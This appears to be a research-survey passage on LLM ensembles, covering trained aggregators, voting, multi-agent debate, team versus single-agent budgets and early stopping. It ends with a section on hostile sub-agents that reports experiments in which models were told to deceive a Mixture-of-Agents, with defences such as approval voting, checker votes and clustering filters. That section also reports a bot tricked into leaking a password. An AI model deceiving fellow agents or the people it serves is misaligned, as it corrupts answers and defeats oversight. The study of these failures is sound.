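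The training problems came from a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 128 solutions, which Zhao and colleagues divided into sixteen sets of eight. They trained the aggregator by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The aggregator wrote eight answers for each set. Each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the known answer and 0 otherwise, so nobody had to judge the reasoning.

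The aggregator's score depended on which sets it trained on. Zhao and colleagues call a set hard if its most common answer is wrong and easy otherwise. An aggregator trained mostly on easy sets can earn nearly every reward by copying the majority, while one trained only on hard sets rarely earns a reward and has little to learn from. The team kept all the hard sets and added half as many easy ones. On AIME25, the 2025 edition of the American examination, this mix scored 50.0%, compared with 46.1% with no easy sets and 46.7% with all of them. The exact proportion mattered less, as even 5% of easy sets gave 48.7%.

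The table compares ways of using eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT.

| Method | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT24 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Majority vote | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Highest score from a 72B scoring model | 56.6% | 40.4% | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Untrained aggregator | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
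| Trained aggregator | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Oracle | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Without training, the aggregator did about as well as a vote, and on AIME24 it did worse. After training, it beat the vote on all four contests. On AIME25, it gained 4.1 of the 15.5 points between the vote and the oracle, or about a quarter. To check whether the extra mathematics practice alone could explain this, Zhao and colleagues trained the solver on the same problems, and its score on AIME25 rose only from 35.7% to 37.2%. Averaging over sixteen sets of solutions per problem removes much of the luck in the sampling, but each contest has only thirty problems, so the results still depend on which problems were chosen.

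The advantage over voting was largest when few of the eight solutions shared the most common answer. If seven solutions agree, they are usually right and the aggregator can only match the vote. If the most common answer appears only twice, the vote is close to a guess, and the aggregator can find a correct answer that appears once by reading the arguments. The aggregator also wrote only about 3,200 tokens (word fragments) on AIME25, compared with 10,600 for a solution written from scratch. Eight solutions and one aggregation used about half as many tokens as a sixteen-way vote and were more accurate on three of the four contests.

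The small aggregator could also combine solutions from a better model, Qwen3-8B. Given eight of them, it beat the vote by only one point on AIME25, where the vote already scored 78.7%, but by more than eight points on HMMT24, where the vote scored 44.6%.

The results are less favorable to the trained aggregator when Qwen3-1.7B writes the candidates with its extended reasoning switched off. On AIME24, the aggregator scored 30.0% with these candidates and a vote scored 18.1%, but Qwen3-1.7B alone solves 50.9% of the problems with its reasoning switched on. If the aggregator was reasoning too, as it did in training, it would have done better without the eight bad solutions.

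### Beating the oracle

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the aggregator answered correctly although all eight candidates were wrong, which an oracle choosing among the candidates could not have done. The problem defines a region of a plane in three-dimensional space and asks for a + b, where the region's area is a√b. The aggregator discussed candidate answers of 15, 28 and 508, but calculated an area of 507√3, which gives the correct answer, 510. It then compared 510 with the candidates' answers, found no match and considered switching to 508, but kept 510 while still expressing doubt.

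Such cases seldom raise the trained aggregator's average score above the oracle's. Across four contests and three sources of candidates, the aggregator scored below the oracle in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was HMMT24 with the candidates written without extended reasoning, where the aggregator scored 17.0% and the oracle 16.1%. The geometry example suggests why such cases may be rare. A model that treats the other answers as evidence may give up a correct answer that none of them shares.

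*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme theoretical example of what reading the answers can add. Suppose the right answer to a yes-or-no question is a bit, 0 or 1, and the aggregator privately knows another bit, Z. Two sub-agents report bits X₁ and X₂, and the right answer is 1 exactly when an odd number of Z, X₁ and X₂ are 1. Each sub-agent's report matches the right answer only half the time, so it is worthless as a vote. But an aggregator that combines both reports with Z is right every time. If the two sub-agents were instead each independently right 80% of the time, they would be much better voters, but the same aggregator would be right only 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues admit that the construction is artificial. It shows that a sub-agent's value to a reader depends on what the reader already knows, so it can't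 be judged from the sub-agent's accuracy alone.

### Votes and readers compared in 2026

Zhang and colleagues also ran a practical comparison of several voting methods and several ways of choosing responses for an aggregator to read. Eight models each answered multiple-choice questions under five different prompts, giving forty responses per question. One question set, CLadder, consists of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Another, AIME, consists of about 1,600 competition problems, each turned into a five-way choice by adding random wrong numbers.

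| Benchmark | Best vote | Best reader in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| AIME, five options | 64.4% | 65.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.2% | 76.5% |

The vote was competitive on the two-answer task but did worse on the other two. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for using the written reasoning, but the gaps in the table are only 1.4 and 0.3 points. Both columns also report whichever of several variants did best on the test questions, which nobody would know beforehand.

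In the main comparison, most methods gave the aggregator five responses. On AIME, the best result was higher with smaller teams, at 71.4% for three responses and 79.6% for four. But the four-response run is hard to trust, because a method that doesn't depend on team size also scored much higher in it. That method, in which the aggregator reads only the responses of the model rated most accurate, scored 76.6% in that run and about 35% in the other two.

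The choice of aggregator made a much larger difference. Aya was the reader in all these AIME results, and it was the weakest of the eight models at solving the problems alone, with about 25% right. AceReason solved about 38% alone, but as the reader it reached only 50.2% with the best way of choosing responses. When it read all forty responses, it got 31.3% right, less than half the accuracy of the vote.

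These experiments also limit the case for Self-MoA. Aya scored 34.9% when it read five responses from the most accurate model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored between 46% and 50% alone. Responses from one model tend to be right or wrong together, and Aya gained little from seeing the same answer five times. Aya scored 65.4% when the researchers built the team by repeatedly adding a response from whichever model most improved its accuracy on 400 questions with known answers. That search needs about 16,000 calls to the aggregator, so it only makes sense for a system that will answer many similar questions.

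*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee et al., 2026) compared the methods at an equal number of model calls, using four small open models and 1,619 questions in law, science, medicine and logic. A vote over twelve responses was right on 69.0% of the questions, and Mixture-of-Agents, with four models in each of three layers, on 70.3%. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation between Mixture-of-Agents runs, which was 1.7 points. Mixture-of-Agents also used twice as many tokens, because each layer reads the previous layer's responses. The differences were larger on some types of question. Mixture-of-Agents scored nearly six points higher than the vote on graduate-level science and on medical cases, but nearly five points lower on stories that require keeping track of where people believe objects are.

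Parulekar and colleagues' own method lies between a vote and a reader, and it formalises what the model did with the restaurant-style bill of 40, 25 and 30. A model breaks each response into steps, and the system merges steps that mean the same thing. A stated fact gets a weight equal to the share of responses that contain it. A derived step gets that share multiplied by the average weight of the premises in its best-supported justification. If 8 of 12 responses contain a step and its premises average 0.5, its weight is 0.33. The answer with the highest weight wins. This method was right on 69.4% of the questions, using four times as many tokens as a vote. It corrected the vote 110 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 91 times. Nearly all of its accuracy gain came from close votes. On ties, it was right 8.6 percentage points more often than a random choice.

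Of the methods compared here, the LLM Council of Wu and colleagues uses the most recent models. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answer the question, and Grok 4.6 merges their answers in two calls. In the first, an "analyst" reads the three answers and writes notes on their claims, conflicts, calculations and sources. In the second, a "writer" composes the final answer from only the question and the notes. The Council scored 70.98, compared with 70.52 for Claude alone, 64.81 for GPT and 62.65 for Gemini. The Council and Claude each beat the other on 49 questions, and the 95% interval for the difference between their scores runs from −0.69 to 1.61. A user who already knows which of the three models is best therefore gains no measurable quality on average from the Council, which produces nearly three times as many output tokens as Claude alone.

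The Council shows how much a reader can gain from better sources. Grok scored 50.19 when answering alone and almost 21 points more when it had the three answers to read. The Council also shows that a synthesiser can behave much like a vote. The final text included 99.1% of the desirable points that all three models had made, 85.7% of those that two had made and 51.1% of those that only one had made. It therefore lost about half of the points made by only one model, although preserving such points is a main reason for reading the answers at all.

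The separate analyst may help here, since a single call that read the same answers and wrote directly kept only 43.7% of the points made by one model. The single call also scored 1.87 points lower overall. However, the provider had served Grok under two version labels. On the 68 questions where both methods ran under the same label, the single call scored 1.69 points higher, so the benefit of the separate analyst is uncertain.

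*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies feeding a model's aggregated answers back to be aggregated again. Zhao and colleagues also found that a single model trained both to solve problems and to aggregate answers did almost as well as two separate models.

### The aggregator's own mistakes

An aggregator that reads and writes can fail in ways that a vote count can't. Adding voters doesn't reduce von Neumann's ε, the chance that the voting component fails. This chance is practically zero for a program that counts votes, but for a language model it can be the largest source of error, as AceReason's 31.3% suggests. Every answer passes through the aggregator, so if it misreads the question, the final answer can still be wrong even when eight sub-agents are correct.

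An aggregator's judgement also depends on things that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the responses. Zhang and colleagues gave AceReason the same five models' responses in different orders. On the AIME questions, it scored 52.4% when the most accurate model's response came last and 50.0% when it came first. Telling AceReason how accurate each model was, with the responses in random order, raised its score on MMLU-Pro from 40.1% to 44.8% but lowered it on CLadder from 79.8% to 77.4%. An aggregator that has also served as a proposer may favour its own earlier reply, as Qwen did with the song. And because the aggregator reads arguments, a sub-agent that argues well for a false answer, by accident or on purpose, can have more influence than it would have with a single vote.

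Sometimes the aggregator overrules all of its sources. One of the Council's questions was about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans. In its notes, the analyst ruled out ranking insurers without comparing the wording of their policies, and the final answer gave conditional advice instead. It scored 57.4, below all three of the answers it was built from, partly because the grading criteria called for a ranking. The caution may have been justified, since the models had no access to the policies. Because the decision is recorded in the notes, a person can at least find it and disagree with it.

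When the final answer matches none of the candidates, it has no votes to support it. It may be a correction, like the 510 in the geometry problem, or a new mistake. A program can detect the mismatch in short answers and send the question for another check, but for a long text, a person would have to trace each claim to its source.

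## Do discussion and larger teams help once the cost is held equal?

Sub-agents can also read each other's answers and revise their own before the system combines them, as the models in the middle layer of Mixture-of-Agents do. Researchers call this *multi-agent debate* when the agents, whether identical or different, repeat it for several rounds and then vote. Supporters of debate often treat two claims as one, although they need different tests. The first is that agents do better if they discuss a question than if they vote immediately. The second is that a team does better than one agent allowed as much computation as the whole team.

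### Discussing or just voting

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested the first claim with five copies of one model on seven benchmarks. For the plain vote, each copy answered once. For the debates, the copies then read each other's latest answers and revised their own over two, three or five rounds before voting. In some debates each copy saw all the others' answers, in some only a few, and in others a central agent combined the answers in each round.

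| Average over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst debate | 65.5% | 56.7% |

Qwen's best debate scored lower than the vote on only two of seven benchmarks, both of them calculations, so the averages make discussion look worse than it was on most subjects. The debate scored 76% on arithmetic expressions, against 99% for the vote, and 88.7% on the school math problems of GSM8K, against 94%. On the other five benchmarks, it matched the vote or beat it by up to 2.7 points. With larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4, the best debate and the vote were within about a point of each other on every benchmark tested. All of these models are now old.

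Earlier studies had reported that debate beats voting, but Choi and colleagues trace part of that result to the programs used to extract the final answers from the agents' responses. With the extraction rule from one earlier study, debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and voting scored 67.0%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%. Under the earlier rule, many correct answers from voting had been marked wrong because the program didn't recognise them.

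### Why discussion may leave accuracy flat

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of discussion. Each agent has a score for every possible answer, measuring how strongly it believes that answer. The probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the agent's total score. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's score for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

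Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. After all five answer, each agent adds 1 to the matching weight for every answer given. On average, three agents answer correctly, which gives each agent a weight of 3 + 3 = 6 on the right answer out of a total of 5 + 5 = 10, and the probability stays at 0.6. If four are right, it rises to 0.7, and if only two are right, it falls to 0.5. These changes cancel on average, so the expected probability is still 0.6.

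A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever it equals the average belief of the agents it receives messages from. This holds for identical agents that all exchange messages with each other, but it can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring and receive messages only from their neighbours.

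The theorem concerns each agent's accuracy, but it also has a consequence for the final vote. In the example, the vote of five agents is right with probability 0.683 if they vote immediately and 0.667 if they discuss for one round first. Each agent is as accurate as before, but all five have been influenced by the same random set of answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

The measured accuracy of the individual agents only partly fits the theory. These are the averages for the five Qwen2.5-7B agents when each saw all the others' answers:

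| Round | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Medicine | Formal logic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 77.4% | 80.2% | 49.4% | 82.3% |
| 2 | 48.8% | 72.7% | 80.2% | 44.9% | 82.8% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 42.5% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 48.6% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 41.6% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 49.4% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 40.5% | 83.4% |

Choi and colleagues call the curves essentially flat, which is fair for medicine and common sense, but accuracy on formal logic fell in every round and ended almost nine points down. The table also seems to start after the agents first exchanged answers. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right, so reading the others' answers had apparently lowered accuracy by 27 points by round 1. A martingale can explain why discussion need not help, but not a loss of that size. One possible cause is the limit of 512 tokens per reply, which leaves agents little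 room to check four other solutions.

### When agents can check arguments or know different things

In the theory, agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. If agents can recognise a sound argument, right answers will persuade more of them than wrong ones, and accuracy should rise. To estimate how much this could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop any agent that gave a right answer from changing it. After five rounds, the vote on formal logic was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary debate.

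Without an answer key, they used the majority answer instead. In one version, agents kept any answer that agreed with the previous round's majority. In another, agents adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. These rules raised the average for five-round debates from 70.8% to 75.2% and 75.8%, still below the 76.9% for a vote without debate.

Discussion did better when the agents had different roles. On 272 medical questions, a team prompted to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer scored 84.2% after two rounds and 82.4% when it voted without discussion, a difference of five questions. On GSM8K, a similar team still did worse with discussion than without it.

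*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a master's thesis that compared three ways of ending a discussion, also found that the subject matters. Agents could talk until they agreed, vote on the proposed answers, or leave the choice to one agent acting as judge. Consensus worked best on questions of knowledge, while voting and judging worked better on questions of logic. A plausible reason is that an agent may recognise a fact it failed to recall once another agent mentions it, whereas slips in a calculation are random and a vote removes them without discussion. The thesis also found that more agents could help but longer discussions lowered performance, and that agents did better when each wrote its own solution first instead of all revising one draft.

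The gains are larger when the agents have found different information. In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave several agents the same research task and let them search the web separately. Whenever an agent filled its working memory, a small trained model condensed that stretch of work into a note on what the agent had established, tried or ruled out. The other agents could see these notes and ask for details from the full record. The table gives results on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online.

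| System | Qwen3.5-35B | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Two agents, findings merged at the end | 44.5% | 59.0% |
| Two agents in a swarm | 45.2% | 56.2% |
| Two agents sharing notes | 50.0% | 71.2% |

The swarm uses a design from the developers of the Kimi models, in which a lead agent creates sub-agents and assigns them tasks. The agents that shared notes beat the swarm by 15 points with DeepSeek and by about five with Qwen. They also beat it on a second search benchmark and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that depend more on reasoning.

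A note about a web page gives its reader evidence, unlike the bare answers in the martingale model. But some of the gain may come from condensing each agent's history, since the notes also replace its own older steps, and that could help a lone agent too. Hu and colleagues' test of team size suggests that sharing helps beyond this. Each agent's average accuracy rose as the team grew from one to five, then levelled off, and each agent made fewer searches because it could use the others' findings.

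### One agent with the whole budget

AgentFugue gives every agent the same allowance, so two agents may use twice as much as one. This is common in studies of teams and does not settle the second claim. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) instead gave a single agent and each team the same total allowance of thinking tokens, the tokens used for reasoning before the final answer. The questions came from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and require several linked facts. An invented example is to name the birthplace of the architect of a certain city's tallest building.

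They tested five kinds of team, all with a model at the end that picks or writes the answer:

- In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into ordered steps, and each worker passes its result to the next.
- In the parallel sub-question team, a planner splits the question into independent parts for separate workers.
- In the role team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the whole question.
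- In the debate team, two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- In the ensemble, several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

The table gives the average accuracy over both benchmarks and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
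| Sequential team | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel sub-questions | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent leads every team by at least three points. At 10,000, it is level with the three designs that rely on redundancy, while the two that split the question still trail by about three and four points. A small budget is especially bad for the ensemble, because each worker gets only a fraction of it. With plenty of tokens, extra reasoning no longer helps the single agent much, so dividing the budget does little harm.

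Most of the teams beat the single agent at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount these results because no design produces useful reasoning with so few tokens. The teams also may not have kept to the limit. On FRAMES, the sequential team using Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% with a nominal 100 tokens and 69.1% with 10,000. The budgets are caps on requested thinking, and Gemini's reported token use is unreliable. In one analysis at 1,000 tokens, the sequential Gemini Flash team wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent and was still less accurate.

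Some individual results go against the averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% on MuSiQue as a debate team with 5,000 tokens, and 41.9% as a single agent. A longer prompt that asked the single agent to consider possible readings of the question first raised its score to 45.5%, closing most of the gap.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. The *data processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory, says that

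I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages made from C cannot contain more information about the answer than C does. An ideal reader of C could always write the same messages itself and then do whatever the team does with them.

The argument is limited because real models are far from ideal readers. A worker's message may save its reader a long calculation even if it contains no new information. The inequality also compares a team with an agent that starts from the same material, so it doesn't apply when agents find different web pages.

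To test what happens when a single agent can't use its material well, Tran and Kiela corrupted the text given to Qwen3-30B and kept the budget at 1,000 tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent did better than the sequential team. At 70%, the team was clearly better. But when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to the clutter in an ordinary long document, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

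The single agent and the sequential team failed on partly different questions. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as a team. At least one of them was right on 39.2% of the questions, compared with 33.1% for the single agent alone. The team considered more people and places, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but it also drifted from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

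### Work that can be divided

Linked questions are poorly suited to testing a team, since each step has to wait for the one before. A team can divide up a task such as comparing the accounts of ten companies, with ten agents each reading one set at the same time. Kim and Liu (2026) report in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary of a Google Research project, that coordination between agents greatly improves performance on tasks that can run in parallel and reduces it on sequential ones. Their model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of tasks it had not seen.

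This is better evidence for teams than most, because the project controlled for computation. The full paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), now covers 260 combinations of model, design and task, and also keeps the tools and prompts the same for each design. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team, from independent workers to a group under a central coordinator. Tran and Kiela report that it also finds the benefit of a team shrinks, and can turn into a loss, as the underlying model gets better. If that continues, a team that helps with today's models may not help with the next ones.

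A team can also help when the material is too long for one model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once. The notes in AgentFugue serve this purpose, but accuracy depends on the size of each agent's window. With two agents, it peaked at 32,000 tokens each. Smaller windows cut off evidence before the system could summarise it, and larger ones filled up with stale material.

In 2025, Anthropic described its own research system, in which a lead agent directs sub-agents. Tran and Kiela cite this description as attributing much of the advantage of teams to extra computation. A user may still want a team if the task is valuable enough to justify the extra computation and one agent can't use more tokens well.

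Adding agents usually raises the total cost, even when each agent uses fewer tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams that build applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, while the total kept rising with team size. A buyer who pays for every token would therefore still pay less for a team of fewer than eight.

### Stopping a vote early

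Voting is easier to make cheaper, because the later votes often can't change the result. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, call nine different models and stop as soon as

votes for the leader > votes for the runner-up + votes still to come.

Voting can stop once no other answer can catch the leader. If the first five of nine votes agree, the remaining four can't change the result. The leader doesn't need an absolute majority. If the first seven votes split 4–1–1–1, the last two can bring a rival to only three. To reach this point sooner, the system first calls the models that most often agreed with the final answer on similar past questions. The order affects how many models it calls but, if their answers stay the same, can't affect which answer wins.

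| Method, average over five benchmarks | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 84.8% | 468 |
| Nine samples from that model, vote | 85.8% | 4,357 |
| Three models, two rounds of debate | 86.2% | 8,499 |
| Nine models, full vote | 87.0% | 7,381 |
| Nine models, early stopping | 87.0% | 4,123 |

Early stopping used an average of 5.84 models instead of nine and cut tokens by 44%. With the models in random order it still saved 31%, so most of the saving comes from the stopping rule. Using five random models for every question took about as many tokens as the full method but lowered accuracy to 85.6%. The nine-model vote with early stopping also beat repeated samples of the best model by 1.2 points with nearly the same number of tokens. It was 2.2 points more accurate than asking that model once, but used almost nine times as many tokens.

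The savings are smallest on hard questions, where a vote has most to correct. The first five models settled 90.1% of the school arithmetic problems but only 33.3% of the graduate science questions in GPQA. Liu and colleagues also list seven GPQA questions on which the system stopped at a wrong answer that the full vote would have corrected. Early stopping and the full vote both scored 70.2% on GPQA, so early stopping must also have correctly answered seven questions that the full vote got wrong. Their stopping rule makes such differences impossible if both methods count the same answers, so some models probably answered differently when called again.

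A system can also use the vote count to decide whether to start a discussion. Liu and colleagues describe a method called DOWN, which begins a debate only when the agents' initial confidence is low. Easy questions then take no more computation than a first answer, and they skip the rounds of revision that might overturn a correct answer.

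## What happens when one of the sub-agents is faulty or hostile?

The voting and discussion methods described so far assume that wrong answers are honest mistakes. But a sub-agent can also work against the system because of tampering, flawed training or something in its input. It may look for the most damaging answer and argue for it persuasively. The aggregator has to stop it from deciding the result, usually without knowing which sub-agent is hostile.

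### Three copies and an approval vote

Christiano proposed a procedure for handling faulty or hostile sub-agents in October 2016. He imagined an agent that is well-intentioned with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε, and asked whether several copies of it could form a system that fails less often than a single copy. He needed one because each added sub-question is another chance of failure.

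In his procedure, three copies talk and then each proposes an action. They vote on the proposals by *approval voting*, in which each voter may approve as many as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random.

Suppose one of the three copies is bad. If the two good copies recognise each other's proposals as good, they approve both and reject the third. Each good proposal then has at least two approvals, and the bad one has only its author's. The bad copy can't get its own proposal chosen, but it can still decide which of the two good ones wins.

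| How the system chooses | Risk | Risk at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A random proposal out of three | ε | 0.01 |
| Good copies always recognise a bad proposal | about 3ε² | 0.0003 |
| A lone bad proposal wins one time in ten | about 0.3ε | 0.003 |

Choosing among three copies' proposals at random leaves the risk at ε. Three copies are about three times as likely as one to include a bad copy, but the system picks that copy's proposal only one time in three. If good copies always recognize a bad proposal, the vote fails only if at least two copies are bad, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³.

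Partial recognition reduces the risk much less. If a lone bad proposal wins with probability c, the risk is about 3cε, so any c below one third helps, but only by a constant factor. Making each copy ten times more reliable makes the group ten times more reliable, compared with a hundred times under perfect recognition. Christiano hoped to get further by repeating the procedure with groups of three in place of single copies. If c stays at 0.1 at every level, three levels and 27 copies reduce the risk from 0.01 to about 0.0003, which perfect recognition achieves with three copies.

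The vote can also do worse than a random choice if the good copies are too lenient. If they approve everything and the bad copy approves only its own proposal, the bad proposal gets three approvals and the others get two each. A bad proposal then wins whenever one of the copies is bad, and the risk rises to about 3ε.

### What the copies must be able to do

Von Neumann's vote among identical machines works because a calculation has one right result, so all the working machines agree. An open question can have many good answers. In Christiano's example, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks among the hundred at random. Three copies will almost always propose three different answers. If the copies with good answers can't agree, the bad answer looks like the rest, and no procedure can bring the risk below 1%. To lower it further, the copies have to settle on one good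 answer together, or at least recognise a good answer that they didn't think of.

The copies also need roughly equal abilities. With ε at 1%, there is about a 3% chance that at least one of three copies is bad, so a bad copy has some influence on more decisions than it would if the system used a single copy. When all the copies are about equally able, the good ones can offset this influence by choosing the better of their two proposals. A much cleverer bad copy could steer them towards a proposal whose flaw they can't foresee. Christiano's extreme case is an agent that is usually a friendly human but occasionally a malicious superintelligence. If two humans deliberate with a superintelligence, they will probably reach the decision it wants.

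Voting on each step of a long task can also fail if only one copy knows the overall plan. Suppose three copies are writing a large program, each with a different design in mind, and they vote to start with the first copy's design. If the first copy later becomes faulty or hostile, the other two can't carry on, because the rest of the design existed only in the first copy's reasoning. Christiano says the copies must therefore develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. He adds that a plan shared by two copies would be enough, as long as the third could arbitrate if one of them failed.

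This discussion leaves each copy less time to think about its own proposal, so the group may be more reliable but less capable than a single copy working alone.

### Inputs on which most copies fail

A commenter on Christiano's proposal objected that it assumes a small probability of failure on every input. An agent may fail most of the time on some inputs, and there voting makes failure more likely, as it does for Condorcet's jurors when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If each copy has a 0.7 probability of being bad on a particular input, at least two of three copies are bad with probability 0.78, so the good copies usually lack a majority even if they recognize each other perfectly.

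The commenter then recognised this as a separate problem, which Christiano calls *security amplification*, of making the inputs that cause bad behaviour harder to find. Reliability amplification is meant for failures that occur at random, whatever the input.

The commenter's next question, why an agent would ever fail if it sees only inputs too simple to cause trouble, is harder to dismiss. If something in the input does cause the failure, all three copies have read it. Language models seem to fail both by chance and because of their input. Copies of a model share their weights and often their prompt, but each samples its words separately, so the same input can make one copy fail and not another.

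*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, September 2026) describes a system that uses this randomness. The system resembles Christiano's approval vote, except that one copy writes an answer and six others only check it. If too few checkers approve, the first copy writes a new answer and the checkers vote again.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. Without checkers, the model gave in or made some other mistake in 62 of 100 trials. With checkers, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, and each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. In the other test, a customer service bot had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to trick it. An older model, GPT-3.5, revealed the password in 22% of trials without checkers and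 in 3.2% of accepted replies with them.

Watts and Sokol say they required four approvals out of six. By their formula, mathematics failures should have fallen to about 4% with a threshold of four, and to about 15% with a threshold of three. The test therefore probably accepted answers with three approvals, and a stricter vote might have done better.

The mathematics checkers saw only the problem and the final answer, so the insistent user couldn't influence them. Withholding whatever misled the first copy is a simple way to keep copies from failing together, and it can be used whenever a checker can do its job without that material. The checkers also don't need to have thought of the same answer, so Christiano's 99 good answers don't cause a problem.

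Watts and Sokol prove that enough checkers and a well-chosen threshold can make the failure rate as low as one likes, provided that checkers approve some good answer more often than every bad one. On the mathematics problem, they extrapolate that reaching one failure in a trillion would take about 109 times the basic cost. But they estimated approval rates from at most a hundred responses to one problem, and a sample of that size would probably miss a rare bad answer that convinces most checkers. If checkers approve such an answer more often than any good one, a stricter vote will favour it.

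### One deceptive member in a Mixture-of-Agents

A hostile sub-agent has more ways to influence an aggregator that reads arguments than it has to influence a vote. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, measured the effect of such sub-agents on a Mixture-of-Agents with three models in the first layer, three in the second and an aggregator at the end. They instructed one or more of these models to mislead the rest.

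On AlpacaEval 2.0, the main test of the original Mixture-of-Agents, the honest system scored 49.2%. With one deceptive model in the second layer, it scored 37.9%, about the same as the aggregator alone (38.1%). One of the seven models therefore cancelled the whole benefit of adding five honest ones to the aggregator. A similar system scored 24.7% when all three second-layer models were deceptive.

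The other test used multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator couldn't see the passage and had to rely on the arguments that reached it. Wolf and colleagues gave the honest models the right answer and the deceptive ones a wrong answer to argue for, so the test measures how easily the aggregator is misled more than how well the team answers questions. In the worst case, one deceptive member reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. In that case, each model had seen only part of the passage, so the honest ones had less evidence against the false claims.

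When every model had the whole passage, one deceptive member did less damage, and the size of the aggregator mattered:

| Llama 3.1 aggregator | All honest | One deceptive member |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 98.2% | 71.8% |
| 70 billion parameters | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| 405 billion parameters | 99.0% | 91.8% |

On AlpacaEval, the system lost about the same number of points whatever the size of the aggregator. The size of the deceptive model made more difference. One with 405 billion parameters lowered the score by 11.3 points, compared with 7.0 for one with 8 billion. This fits Christiano's worry about unequal abilities, but a mid-sized deceptive model lowered the score by only 4.5 points, so the harm didn't increase steadily with size.

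False arguments also spread through honest models. With the 70-billion-parameter aggregator, three deceptive models reduced accuracy to 64.2% when placed in the second layer and to 23.2% when placed in the first. In the latter case, the honest second-layer models had the right answer but still repeated enough of the false arguments to mislead the aggregator. When the deceptive models were in the second layer, they received honest arguments from the first, which seems to have made their replies less misleading.

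Wolf and colleagues recovered much of the loss with a simple filter. It converts the second-layer replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, sorts them into two groups and discards the smaller group before the aggregator reads the replies. This raised accuracy on the passages from 44% to 82% and restored the full score on AlpacaEval. The filter relies on deceptive replies being in the minority. If two of three replies were deceptive and similar, it would discard the honest one. It can also discard a correct answer that only one model found.

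In these experiments, researchers told models from 2024 to deceive. The results show how much damage a deceptive member can do, but not how often a model would deceive without such instructions.

### Consensus sampling

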